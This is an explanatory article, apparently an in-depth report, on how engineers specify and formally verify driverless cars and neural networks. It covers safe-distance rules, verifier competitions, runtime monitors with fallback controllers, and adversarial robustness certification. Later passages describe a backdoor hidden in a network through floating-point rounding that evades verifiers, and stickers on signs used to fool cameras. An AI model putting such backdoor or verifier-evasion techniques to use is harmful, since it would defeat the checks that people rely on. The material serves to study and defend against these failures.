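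Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s, or 72 km/h. The rear car takes 0.5 s to respond and accelerates at 3 m/s² during that time, so it covers 10.4 m and reaches 21.5 m/s. The front car brakes at 8 m/s² and stops after 25 m. If the rear car brakes at 4 m/s², it needs another 57.8 m to stop, so the gap must be 10.4 + 57.8 − 25 = 43.2 m. If it brakes at 6 m/s², it needs only 38.5 m, and a gap of 23.9 m is enough.

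| Rear car brakes at | Front car brakes at no more than | Safe gap |
|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² or more | 8 m/s² | 23.9 m |
| 4 m/s² or more | 8 m/s² | 43.2 m |
| 4 m/s² or more | 10 m/s² | 48.2 m |
| 4 m/s² or more | no limit | 68.2 m |

The guarantee depends on these braking figures. Suppose engineers assume the car brakes at 6 m/s² and it keeps a gap of 23.9 m, but the road is wet and it brakes at only 4 m/s². In the worst case, it hits the stationary car in front at about 12 m/s, or 45 km/h.

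A car also breaks a bare "always keep a safe distance" rule, through no fault of its own, whenever somebody cuts in front of it. (Lin and colleagues simplify their formula by leaving out prior cut-ins.) RSS instead specifies what the rear car must do once the gap is too small. It may not accelerate at more than a during the response time, and it must then brake at b or more until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. For a single lane, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that responds this way never hits the one in front, provided the front car doesn't reverse or brake harder than B.

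The rear car can't determine how hard the car ahead can brake, so its following distance depends on an assumed limit. A higher limit is more likely to hold but requires a longer gap. With no limit, the rear car would have to treat every car in front as if it were standing still. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues think this would prevent a normal flow of traffic, and they want regulators to set the values.

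Other ways of defining the distance give different answers. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) mentions a German rule of thumb that the gap in metres should be half the speed in km/h, or 36 m at 72 km/h. Lin and colleagues' formula ignores acceleration during the response and gives 35 m if the rear car brakes at 4 m/s². None of these figures is absurd, and we can't choose between them by mathematics alone, because the choice depends on facts about tyres and weather and on how much risk people will accept to keep traffic moving.

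### What is hard to specify

Following distance is among the easier driving rules to write down, because physics determines most of it. A rule about pedestrians is harder to write, because physics doesn't define "pedestrian". *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024), a paper by a working group of the engineering body IEEE, discusses the requirement "if you see a pedestrian, stop at least ten feet away". This requirement means something different when the car perceives the pedestrian, when it decides what to do and when it carries out the decision.

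A camera records a pedestrian as a pattern in a large grid of pixel values. Nobody knows how to write a formula that is true of every pattern showing a person and false of all others, so engineers train neural networks on labelled pictures instead. The decision-making software treats an object as a pedestrian only if the network has labelled it one, so the rule, like the red-light proof, covers only what the perception software reports. If the network labels a crouching child as a bin, the car can hit her without breaking the rule.

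Courtesy is hard to specify for a different reason. Abeywickrama and colleagues cite Rule 163 of the UK Highway Code, which tells overtaking drivers to move back to the left "as soon as you can but do not cut in". The Code also asks drivers not to pull out in a way that makes somebody else slow down. The other driver partly decides whether to slow down, so a specification has to include a guess about his behaviour. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) calls the line between assertive and aggressive driving social, because it depends on what a particular society accepts.

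An autonomous car that is too cautious may not get anywhere. Abeywickrama and colleagues give the example of a busy market square where people wander across the road. The car's safest option is to wait until the way ahead is completely clear, but it would make more progress by creeping forward. Manas and colleagues describe the same problem at a four-way stop, where a car that never creeps forward might wait forever, although creeping out too early can be an offence.

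Engineers can base numerical thresholds on how people drive. Manas and colleagues report that one project used hundreds of recorded lane changes to work out how far a car must drift sideways before it interferes with another. Another project allowed 5% over the speed limit, to match how police enforce it. This is a reasonable way to get a usable threshold, but it assumes that people usually drive as they should.

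Rules can also contradict each other. On German motorways, traffic on the main carriageway has right of way over joining traffic. The law also requires drivers to let others in one by one where a lane ends (the "zipper merge"). Esterle and colleagues found that the law doesn't make the second rule an exception to the first, so the two conflict. They add that courts often split the blame when cars collide during such a merge.

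Lin and colleagues ran into such a conflict in one of their test scenes. A car approached a junction behind another vehicle at 7.7 m/s. It was going too fast to keep a safe distance without braking abruptly, and German law forbids abrupt braking without a reason. The system found no action that satisfied both rules, so it fell back on its emergency plan and stopped.

That looks like the right decision, but the formal rule permits it only because Lin and colleagues define a justified reason for braking as the car carrying out its emergency plan. This definition replaces a legal idea about good reasons with a test of which part of the software is running. Taken literally, it means a bug that set off the emergency plan on an empty road would also justify braking.

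One general way to resolve conflicts is a rulebook, which ranks the rules so that the car can break a minor one to keep a more important one. In the version Manas and colleagues describe, not harming pedestrians ranks above traffic law, which ranks above local etiquette. The ranking determines what the car should do and gives people something definite to argue about. But it covers only the rules somebody has thought to include, and Manas and colleagues call encoding the full traffic code of even one jurisdiction "daunting".

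Harms that nobody listed are the worst problem, because nothing draws attention to them. Abeywickrama and colleagues give an example of a harmless omission. A specification for a warehouse robot required it never to hit a wall. The program meant to build a controller from it reported that none could exist, because the specification didn't rule out walls moving and hitting the robot. Whoever wrote the specification could then add the assumption that walls stay where they are.

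A missing requirement produces no such message. A taxi could obey every rule in its specification and still let its passenger out beside an open manhole, and every proof would succeed because none of them covered that hazard.

### The objection that proofs are about models

The worry that proofs don't cover what people care about long predates driverless cars. In 1979 the computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis published "Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs", which disputed the idea that proofs could do for software what they do for mathematics. They argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem because colleagues read the proof, argue about it and use the result in their own work. Proofs about programs, they said, are so long and dull that hardly anyone reads them, so people have less confidence in them. They also pointed out that people's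 needs are informal, so the step from a need to a formal specification has to be informal as well.

The philosopher James Fetzer made a different argument in "Program Verification: The Very Idea" (1988), that no proof can guarantee what a physical machine will do. A proof can show what a program does on an abstract machine, because an abstract machine always does what its definition says. Only observation can show whether a real computer behaves as defined. By this argument, the 23.9 m result is about two points moving along a line, and whether it applies to two cars is an empirical question.

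Verification researchers have a fairly good answer to the point about readers. Software can now check every step of a long proof, so people can concentrate on the checker and the statement it proved. The point about the informal step still holds, and "pedestrian" is a good example.

Fetzer's article drew angry letters from verification researchers, who complained that he was refuting a claim they had never made. They had a point. Engineers use a model to calculate whether a bridge will stand, and the calculation is useful even though the real bridge might contain bad steel. A proof about a model likewise narrows down what could go wrong in reality. In the following-distance example, the remaining doubt is mostly about the response time and the two braking figures, and engineers can test brakes on a wet road. This defence is weaker when a proof assumes that the cameras will detect every pedestrian,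 because nobody has a comparable test for that.

Researchers have also extended the proofs from models to code. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses a theorem prover to prove the RSS rule for cars in line, then compiles the verified model into Python code in steps that preserve the proof. Monitors derived from the model check whether cars in a simulator move as the model predicts. The guarantee does not extend to physical cars. Leahy and colleagues write that it is also unclear how to verify that a system's representation of its surroundings is correct.

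### Whether a specification is useful without a proof

Some defenders of formal specification concede that it doesn't provide certainty but say a specification is still worth writing because it exposes disagreements and gives monitors something to check.

The evidence for the first benefit is good. Esterle and colleagues found the conflict between right of way and the zipper merge by trying to formalise both. When they ran their formulas on recorded traffic, they also found errors in their own definitions. RSS makes its users choose a braking figure, whereas the law requires only a "sufficient" distance. Abeywickrama and colleagues add that an incomplete specification is fine for learning about a system, since it gives feedback with little effort, but its gaps can make the result of a proof wrong.

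A drawback of formalising rules is false precision. German courts have ruled that a lorry must be at least 10 km/h faster than the vehicle it overtakes. Finding no figure for cars, Esterle and colleagues used the same one. They say so openly, but the number will look official to someone who sees only the finished formula.

A specification can also be used to monitor and test a car without proving anything about it, as Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and Fainekos (2020) show in *Search-based Test-Case Generation by Monitoring Responsibility Safety Rules*. They wrote the RSS rules in signal temporal logic, which gives a score for how far a car is from breaking a rule or how badly it has broken it. For instance, a gap of 30 m where the rule requires 43.2 m would score −13.2. A search program then varies simulated highway scenes to find those with the worst scores. A plain "no collisions" rule would also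 flag crashes the car could not have prevented. The RSS rules help testers filter those out and keep the scenes in which the car responded badly.

Leahy and colleagues note that a monitor can detect when a vehicle on the road no longer slows down as quickly as required. This is the fault that invalidated the 23.9 m guarantee. But somebody still has to specify whether the car should then brake earlier, stop altogether or drive only in safer conditions. A monitor that relies on the car's own perception software will also miss that software's errors, so if the network labels the child as a bin, the monitor will record that the car obeyed the rule.

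An attempted proof can be useful even if it fails. *Can we trust the systems we now rely on?*, by the journalist Adam Green, describes work on a German media law that requires automatically produced content to be identifiable as such. Luca Arnaboldi, a computer security researcher at the University of Birmingham, and his collaborators tried to prove that an AI system would admit to being automated however a user phrased the question. They couldn't cover every phrasing, but the lawyers on the project thought the analysis was still useful because a company could use it to argue that it had made its best effort to comply. That helps the company more than the user, who may still choose a phrasing for which the system gives the wrong answer.

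A specification is more useful to people outside the company if they can see it. If a manufacturer publishes the braking figure it assumed, a regulator can demand brake tests in the rain, and an investigator can work out after a crash whether the car was too close. Accident records also become more informative, because people can count how often cars broke the rule without hitting anything. If the figure stays in the code, two companies can both advertise a mathematically proven safe distance even though one company's cars keep 24 m and the other's keep 43 m.

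## Proving that a system meets its specification

Once a company has set its braking figure and written the rule as a formula, someone still has to show that the car's software obeys it. Engineers have established ways to do this for a short braking controller, because a person wrote every line of it for a reason. A neural network is harder to verify because its behaviour depends on thousands or millions of parameters, which are numbers that a training program adjusted until the outputs looked right. Nobody can read those numbers and say what each one is for. Testing can't prove that the network obeys the rule, because each test tries only one input, and even two sensor readings can combine in more ways than anyone could try.

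### How a verifier proves a claim about a network

A neural network passes numbers through layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, then adds up the results and a constant. In the most common design, it then replaces a negative total with zero, a step known as a ReLU. A verifier is a program that takes a network, a set of inputs and a claim about the output. It tries to prove the claim for every input in the set or to find a counterexample, an input in the set for which the claim fails.

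A network with two inputs and two neurons is small enough to verify by hand:

> y = max(0, x₁ − x₂) − max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

Suppose x₁ can be anything from 0.6 to 0.8 and x₂ anything from 0.1 to 0.3. The claim is that y is always greater than 0.25.

The cheapest method is to pass the lowest and highest possible values through the network, one layer at a time:

1. For the first neuron, x₁ − x₂ lies between 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3 and 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. It is never negative, so the ReLU changes nothing.
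2. For the second neuron, x₁ + x₂ − 1 lies between −0.3 and 0.1. After the ReLU, it lies between 0 and 0.1.
3. The output is therefore at least 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2.

This bound is correct but too low to prove the claim, because step 3 combines two situations that can't occur together. The first neuron is at its lowest when x₁ is 0.6, and the second is at its highest when x₁ is 0.8.

A better method tracks how each neuron depends on the inputs. The second neuron's output, plotted against x₁ + x₂ − 1, is flat up to zero and then rises. Between −0.3 and 0.1, it never goes above the straight line joining its endpoints, so it is at most 0.25 × (x₁ + x₂ − 0.7). Substituting this into the formula gives y ≥ 0.75x₁ − 1.25x₂ + 0.175, which is lowest when x₁ is 0.6 and x₂ is 0.3. The new bound is 0.25, which is just short of proving that y is *greater* than 0.25.

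The verifier now has to split the problem according to the sign of x₁ + x₂ − 1:

- If it is zero or negative, the second neuron outputs 0. Then y = x₁ − x₂, which is at least 0.3.
- If it is positive, then y = (x₁ − x₂) − (x₁ + x₂ − 1) = 1 − 2x₂, which is at least 0.4.

One of these cases must hold, so y is at least 0.3, which proves the claim. If the claim had been that y is greater than 0.35, the verifier could have returned the counterexample x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.3, for which y is 0.3.

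Only one neuron needed a split here. With n such neurons there can be 2ⁿ cases, or about 10⁹⁰ for 300 neurons. Verifiers avoid most of these cases by using branch and bound. They start with bounds that are quick to compute, split only where those bounds are too loose, and then bound each part again. For networks with few inputs, they can also split the input ranges instead of the neurons. But the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network.

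A verifier is sound if it never declares a false claim proved, and complete if it proves every true one. The low-compute method in the example is sound but incomplete, because its bound of 0.2, although correct, was not enough to prove a true claim.

### From aircraft advice to photographs

The usual starting point for this field is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has 300 neurons, takes five numbers describing the situation and scores five possible advisories. A typical property to verify might be that the network never advises "no turn" when another aircraft is close and straight ahead. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues presented a verifier, Reluplex, and tested it on ten such properties. The original runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification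 of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

The 2026 competition used the same networks and properties, which give 186 claims to check, and allowed just under two minutes for each. Three verifiers settled all of them, proving 139 and finding counterexamples to the other 47, so even these much-studied networks violate some of the properties researchers wrote for them.

ACAS Xu was one of 24 groups of problems in the competition's main track, up from 16 that Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) reported in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The winner in 2026 was α,β-CROWN, from a team led at the University of Illinois. It settled 3,164 of 3,373 claims, or 94%, proving 1,982 and refuting 1,182. It combines the straight-line bounds of the worked example with branch and bound, and runs on graphics processors. Its results on six of the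 groups were:

| What the network does | Parameters | Claims | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advises aircraft on turns (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Classifies sentences | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Recognises traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Labels small photographs | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Labels small photographs (vision transformer) | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
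| Labels larger photographs (VGGNet16) | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Size clearly isn't all that makes a network hard to verify. The transformers, which use more complicated operations than ReLUs, left 77 claims unsettled with fewer than 80,000 parameters, while the winner proved every claim about a network with 138 million. The choice of claims also matters a lot. Some of the VGGNet16 claims concern a change to a single pixel, whereas the people who prepared the transformer claims had removed the ones that a simple method could prove. So the 94% describes a particular collection of questions. It would be a mistake to read it as the share of safety claims that verifiers can handle. (A deliberately basic verifier, entered as a baseline, settled 46% of the same collection.)

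Most of the claims about images are that the label stays the same if every pixel changes by at most a small amount. For the transformers, that amount was 1/255, the smallest step in brightness that an ordinary image file can record. These transformers label only about 60% of unaltered images correctly, and a label can be wrong even if it is proven not to change.

The traffic-sign results are the most discouraging for driving. No verifier in the competition proved any of the 45 claims, which allowed each pixel value to change by between 1 and 15 units, and the winner found counterexamples to 36. The networks were unusual because nearly all their parameters were restricted to +1 and −1 to save energy, so other sign-reading networks may do better.

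Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes the networks less accurate. Ladner and colleagues describe one network, trained to withstand changes of 2/255, that labelled 84% of test images correctly. α,β-CROWN could prove the label safe for 66% of the test images. For a network of the same design trained to withstand 8/255, the figures were 57% and 35%. A driverless car that misclassified 43% of images would be useless, even if small changes didn't alter its answers.

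The sentence networks raise the same problem of phrasing as the German media-law project. Luca Arnaboldi, who worked on that project, also helped prepare these claims. Some of the claims concern users who ask whether they are talking to a machine, and others concern medical queries. The researchers took a sentence, generated rewordings of it, turned each rewording into a list of 30 numbers and drew the smallest box that contained all the lists. The claim was that the network classifies every point in the box correctly.

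α,β-CROWN refuted 61% of these claims. That is less alarming than it sounds, because a point in the box may not correspond to any sentence a person could type. The proofs are also less reassuring than they sound, because a rewording that nobody generated may lie outside the box.

### Verifiers that prove false claims

A verifier is itself a program and can have bugs. A counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it, but when a verifier outputs only "proved", it gives no input to test, so a false proof can go unnoticed unless someone finds a counterexample.

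In the 2026 competition, the verifier ACT reported proofs of all 200 transformer claims, while no other verifier proved more than 123. ACT may use a better method for transformers, but it settled only a quarter of the claims about the small-photograph networks, compared with the winner's 80%. The people who prepared the transformer claims had also removed most of those with known counterexamples, and they warn that the remaining set may not expose unsound verifiers. The 100% score is therefore hard to interpret without an independent check.

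One remedy is to plant counterexamples. The competition included 60 claims, some of which their makers had designed to be false in ways that the usual search methods struggle to detect. A verifier that "proves" one of these is wrong. The competition deducts 150 points for an incorrect result and gives 10 for a correct one. On these claims, α,β-CROWN incurred one penalty and NeuralSAT, which came fourth overall, incurred eight. The published counts combine false proofs with counterexamples that a verifier failed to document properly, so each count is an upper limit on false proofs.

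Rounding causes subtler failures. Computers usually store numbers with a limited number of digits and round at each step, so the order of the steps can change the result. In the common 64-bit format, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ comes to 0, because the format can't store 2⁵³ + 1 exactly and rounds it to 2⁵³. Reordering the sum as 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1.

A claim can therefore be true in exact arithmetic and false on a particular computer. Until 2026 the competition accepted counterexamples slightly outside the permitted limits, so it could count contradictory answers as correct. It now checks the inputs exactly, but still gives full points for a counterexample if the network's output misses the required value by no more than 0.0001. It doesn't use such a counterexample to penalise a verifier that claimed a proof.

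The scoring seems to have missed at least one contradiction. On 50 claims about adaptive cruise control, the winner reported 34 proofs and 16 counterexamples, while two other verifiers each reported 17 counterexamples. No verifier lost points, although these totals can't all be right.

### When the deployed network differs from the verified one

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, used rounding to attack a network that reads handwritten digits with about 98% accuracy. They added a few neurons that compute sums like the one with 2⁵³. Depending on how the sum is rounded, the network either behaves normally or the added neurons reduce its accuracy to 0.11%.

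One version of the network worked in 64-bit arithmetic but failed in 32-bit. Another, running on a graphics processor, failed when it processed the digits one at a time but worked when it processed them in batches of ten. The parameters were identical in both cases.

Szász and colleagues then tried ten set-ups of well-known verifiers on the altered networks. All ten caught the easiest attack but missed two others, one triggered by the precision of the arithmetic and one by a rare order of addition. The second took effect in none of the eight environments they tested. They argue that a verifier should have caught it anyway, because nobody can list every order in which real hardware might do the addition.

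In these two cases, the verifiers correctly bounded what the network would output in exact arithmetic, where the backdoor doesn't exist. Doing the verification in exact arithmetic would not expose the backdoor either, because a car runs the network with rounding. An earlier attack, by Zombori and colleagues in 2021, instead exploited rounding inside the verifier. When Szász and colleagues repeated that attack, it fooled three of the eight set-ups that could process the network.

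How much rounding matters depends on who built the network. A carmaker that buys a network from a supplier it doesn't trust shouldn't accept a proof that ignores rounding. If nobody is trying to cheat, rounding errors are usually tiny compared with the margin in the proof. In the worked example, the true minimum of 0.3 is 0.05 above the required 0.25, and 32-bit rounding would change y by less than a millionth. Rounding errors are more dangerous when a claim is only barely true, and in large networks where small errors can grow.

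Researchers have proposed several repairs:

- **Verify the exact computation that will run.** If developers fix the hardware, the precision and the order of every sum, ordinary bounds can cover the deployed network, provided the verifier follows the same steps. A new chip would then require a new proof.
- **Avoid floating-point numbers.** Fixed-point arithmetic has a known maximum rounding error, which a proof can take into account.
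- **Make verifiers show their work.** Ladner and colleagues would eventually like the competition to require a written proof for every claim that a verifier says is true, so that a simpler program can check it.

The third repair would catch bugs in the verifier, but it would catch the attack by Szász and colleagues only if the proof also described the rounding. Work on the rounding problem continues, for example in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026).

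Vibecheck, the verifier that came second in 2026, makes checkable proofs look more urgent. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it in two months with an AI coding assistant. It settled 3,108 claims, 56 fewer than the winner, and received no penalties. That is a very good record. But people who rely on its proofs because of that record would be trusting code that an AI system largely wrote, much as passengers trust the spaceship nobody understands.

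### Proving the decisions instead of the network

Engineers can avoid much of this difficulty if the network only identifies what is around the car and a separate program of readable rules chooses what to do. Michael Fisher, Louise Dennis and their co-authors have developed ways to verify such programs by model checking, in which software searches every state the program can reach for one that breaks the specification.

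A taxi's decision program might use four yes-or-no beliefs about whether the light is red, the junction is clear, a pedestrian is ahead, and an ambulance is behind. The specification requires that the program never choose to go while it believes the light is red. An engineer has written a rule that the taxi should pull forward if an ambulance is behind it and the junction is clear. The model checker tries all 16 combinations of beliefs and finds one in which the light is red, the junction is clear, no pedestrian is ahead, and an ambulance is behind. In that case the program chooses to go, which violates the specification.

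Such a result is more useful than a counterexample made of pixel values, because people can discuss it. The engineers may decide that the ambulance rule is wrong, or that the specification needs an exception.

*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes the Care-O-bot, a robot assistant that works in an ordinary house fitted with sensors at the University of Hertfordshire. High-level rules control when it moves, speaks or changes its lights, and researchers used model checking to verify properties of its decisions. Users can also create new behaviours for the robot, which the original proof would not cover, so the researchers provided verification support for those too.

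Model checking also becomes difficult at scale. Four beliefs give 16 combinations, but 40 give about a trillion, and the checker must also consider how the beliefs change over time. Farrell and colleagues describe a compromise between systems that reason with explicit rules, which are often easier to understand and verify, and systems that learn from data, which usually cope better with large problems.

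The proof also takes the program's beliefs as given, so it doesn't cover perception errors such as labelling the child as a bin. A network trained to turn camera images directly into steering commands has no separate decision program to check.

### A monitor and a simpler controller

Another approach lets a network drive but doesn't rely on it for safety. A monitor watches the car, and when the situation becomes risky, it hands control to a much simpler program that engineers have verified. The monitor must switch before the car breaks a rule, while the simpler program still has time to keep the car safe.

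The rule for following distance shows how this could work. In the example of two cars at 20 m/s, the safe gap was 43.2 m if the rear car brakes at 4 m/s². While the gap is larger than that, the network could drive freely as long as something keeps its acceleration within the RSS limit. When the gap becomes too small, the simple controller would take over and respond as RSS prescribes. The proof by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues then applies regardless of how the network works or how many parameters it has.

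The guarantee still depends on the braking figures and on measuring the gap correctly. In heavy traffic, other cars will often fill a 43 m gap, so the simple controller would keep taking over from the network and the ride would be slow and jerky. If the monitor assumed stronger brakes, the required gap would be shorter and the network would drive more often, but the guarantee would fail on a wet road. Lin and colleagues' system for checking a language model's driving decisions is similar, with an emergency plan as the fallback.

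Monitors can also reveal that a specification was unrealistic. Farrell and colleagues describe a robot arm that has to find a good place to grip a piece of space debris, grasp it and pull it closer without a collision. The researchers wrote 20 requirements, checked the design and attached monitors to the running software. The monitors could detect faults that the researchers introduced on purpose. The experiments also revealed requirements that the arm seemed to satisfy in simulation but that the physical hardware could not meet.

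The fallback needs its own specification and proof. Stopping may be good enough for a delivery robot on a pavement, but Farrell and colleagues also describe a drone that inspects underground mines, where there is no GPS. If it loses its signal, it has to retrace its path and land, and a mistake on the way back could damage the mine or, in the worst case, cause a fire or an explosion. A fallback controller takes over when the desired behaviour is no longer possible, and Leahy and colleagues note that there has been less work on what counts as reasonable behaviour in that situation.

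### The case for hybrid design

Sifakis and Harel (2023), in *Trustworthy Autonomous System Development*, argue for combining learned and engineered parts throughout a system because they think each approach fails on its own. Traditional engineering of critical systems, which starts from explicit models, can't handle the complexity of open roads. End-to-end machine learning systems can handle more of it, but nobody has a rigorous way to validate them.

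They divide an autonomous agent's work into five functions. For a car, these are:

1. perception, which recognises other cars, pedestrians and traffic lights in the sensor data;
2. reflection, which builds and updates a model of the car and its surroundings;
3. goal management, which chooses goals that are compatible with one another, such as avoiding a collision and reaching the next exit;
4. planning, which turns those goals into commands to brake, steer or accelerate;
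5. knowledge management, which stores useful facts, such as how fast a type of car can go, and adds new ones.

The car may have to repeat this cycle about ten times a second to drive safely. Neural networks are currently the best technology for perception. Sifakis and Harel's hybrid design assumes that goal management and planning use explicit models, so engineers can analyse those parts with existing methods. Sifakis and Harel expect to give up some performance for trustworthiness.

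There is a good case for having a neural network handle perception and explicit rules handle planning. Engineers can verify the rules, and after a crash the division may help investigators find out whether the error was in perception or planning. But the planning still depends on the network's output. A learned planner might also handle some situations better than explicit rules can, so the design that is easier to verify could have more accidents, and only performance on the road can show whether it does.

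Sifakis and Harel consider simulation and testing the only realistic way to assess a whole car, and do not claim that hybrid design would make it possible to prove that one meets its specification. They say that even simulation and testing need better models and clearer criteria for success. They are also sceptical of trying to prevent every hazard at the design stage, because that assumes engineers can list all the causes of danger in advance. This is one reason some developers now put more effort into checks that run while the system operates.

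### What a correct proof leaves uncovered

Even a flawless proof covers only the inputs that its specification defines, however well written the specification is. One group of networks in the 2026 competition recognises objects for indoor robots, and the claims concern movements of the camera. The winner settled 99 of the 100 claims and proved 93. But the movements were tiny, such as a shift of 0.01 millimetres or a turn of 0.00025 degrees, and a robot's camera will move much further when the robot rolls over the edge of a carpet.

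Researchers have tried to define more realistic sets of inputs by using a second network to generate images. For one group of 21 claims, the generator draws a camera view of a vehicle at a chosen distance, and four other numbers control the rest of the scene. The network being verified estimates the distance from the image. The verifier treats the two networks as one and checks whether the estimate stays close to the chosen distance. One verifier, α,β-CROWN, proved 8 of the claims and refuted 12.

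Using an image generator is a clever way around the problem that nobody can write a formula for "a picture of a car 20 metres ahead". The proof then covers every picture the generator can produce within the chosen limits. It covers the pictures a real camera would take only if the generator is very good, which nobody has proved.

Engineers also have to show how a proof about one part of a system bears on the safety of the whole. Leahy and colleagues give the example of requiring that a car have fewer than one accident per million hours in daylight on major highways. Engineers can't confirm this from data beforehand, because collecting the data would mean putting unverified cars on the road for a long time. Instead, they derive requirements for the sensors, brakes and control software that should together achieve the target, and a proof may show that the software meets its requirements. They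 still have to show that meeting all the requirements would achieve the target, and Leahy and colleagues say this step needs more research.

Every proof also assumes an operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which the system is meant to work. A car can sometimes detect that it has left this domain, such as when its map ends. An error in the description of the domain is harder to detect, because everything still looks normal according to that description. Leahy and colleagues suggest that a system might eventually keep track of its own verification, detect when conditions have weakened that verification, and run new simulations or tests. They admit that someone would also have to verify the component that does this.

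Sifakis and Harel point out that companies can change a car's critical software remotely, contrary to standard engineering practice. The old proof then applies to a program that the car no longer runs. Engineers can repeat the proof if the updated part is a small controller. If it is the network that recognises pedestrians, it probably never had a proof, so they have to test how the new version performs in fog, in low sun and with stickers on signs.

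## Testing robustness against attacks and changed conditions

Fog and low sun degrade a camera's image by accident, but someone may put a sticker on a stop sign to make cars miss it. Deliberate attacks need different tests from changed conditions because an attacker can search for the one image that a network gets wrong.

An adversarial perturbation is a change that an attacker makes to an input to cause a system to fail. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) prefer the broader term "adversarial example", which they define as any input that an attacker designed to cause a mistake, even if it isn't an altered version of another input.

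No system withstands every conceivable attacker, so a test needs a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can do. For somebody who is attacking a stop sign, the model has to settle four things:

- **Goal.** Will any wrong label do, or does she need the car to read a 70 mph limit?
- **Knowledge.** Does she have the network's parameters, or can she only show it pictures and see the answers?
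- **Means.** Can she alter the pixel values inside the camera, or only put stickers on the sign?
- **Order of play.** Do the engineers get to study her attack and retrain the network, or does she get to study the finished car?

The last of these matters a great deal because the side that moves second has the advantage. As Gilmer and colleagues point out, engineers who have seen an attack can train a network to resist it.

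A manufacturer that calls its network robust could mean three different things. The network may have survived a set of known attacks, which shows only that those attacks failed. Somebody may have proved that no input change below a certain size alters the network's label. Or the network may have stayed accurate when conditions changed without an attacker, for instance in snow or in a new city.

### A guarantee measured in pixels

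The first kind of result has a poor history. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, note that stronger attacks later broke many defences that had seemed to work. They wanted a guarantee instead, and they wanted it for networks too large for exact proofs. Their method, randomized smoothing, assumes nothing about how the network works:

1. Make many copies of a picture and add random noise to every colour value in each copy. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, on a scale where colour values run from 0 to 1.
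2. Run the network on all the copies and count the labels.
3. Give the most common label as the answer.
4. From that label's share of the copies, calculate how far an attacker would have to move the picture before a different label could win.

The distance in step 4 is the certified radius:

> R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Here p is a lower bound on the probability that the network gives a noisy copy the top label. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations from the mean of a bell curve. Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33, because 99% of the curve lies below that point. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the radius is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16.

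The proof considers the worst network that fits the evidence. Suppose the network labels 99% of the noisy copies "stop". The other 1% do the most damage if they all lie on the same side of the picture, beyond a flat boundary 2.33 standard deviations away. If the attacker moves the picture straight towards that boundary, the noisy copies move with it. Once the picture reaches the boundary, half of the copies are on the wrong side and "stop" loses its majority. Any shorter move leaves "stop" ahead. Cohen and colleagues prove that nobody can guarantee a larger distance without knowing more about the network.

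Engineers have to estimate p from a sample. If they try 100 noisy copies and the network labels every one "stop", they can claim with 99.9% confidence only that p is at least 0.933, which gives a radius of 0.75. More copies give a better bound, but a car would have to run its network on all of them for every camera frame.

The distance between two pictures is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in their colour values. If colour values are scaled to run from 0 to 1, a radius of 1.16 lets an attacker change 100 values by about 30 steps each on the usual scale of 0 to 255, 1,000 values by about 9 steps each, or all 150,528 values in a picture of 224 by 224 pixels by less than one step each.

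The changes the certificate covers are tiny compared with those on a road. A cloud that darkens every value by 20 steps moves the picture by about 30, which is about 26 times the radius. A sticker that covers 1,000 pixels and changes their colours by 100 steps moves it by about 21. The network may cope well with both changes, but the certificate covers neither, and it applies only to that one picture.

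The noise has a cost too, because it makes pictures harder to recognise. Cohen and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories:

| Noise (σ) | Unaltered photographs labelled correctly | Certified radius | Photographs labelled correctly, with that radius certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 0.5 | 49% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 1 | 37% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 2 | 19% |
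| 1 | 44% | 3 | 12% |

These results were impressive in 2019 because no other method could certify anything on pictures of this size. But the accuracy is too low for a car, as it was with the networks trained to be easier to verify. Standard smoothing covers only a ball around the picture, so researchers have since worked on certifying regions of other shapes, according to *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022).

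### Why no margin can hold everywhere

The table gives the share of pictures that reach each radius. A regulator might reasonably go further and ask that whenever the car reads "stop", it would also read "stop" on every picture within some fixed distance. The philosopher Levin Hornischer (2025), in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, proves that under plausible assumptions no system that does something interesting can meet this requirement.

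He calls a behaviour, such as labelling a picture "stop", robust on an input if the system also shows it on every relevantly similar input. In the simplest version, two inputs are similar if the distance between them is less than some fixed number ε. He assumes only that a trustworthy behaviour is robust wherever it occurs, without defining trustworthiness.

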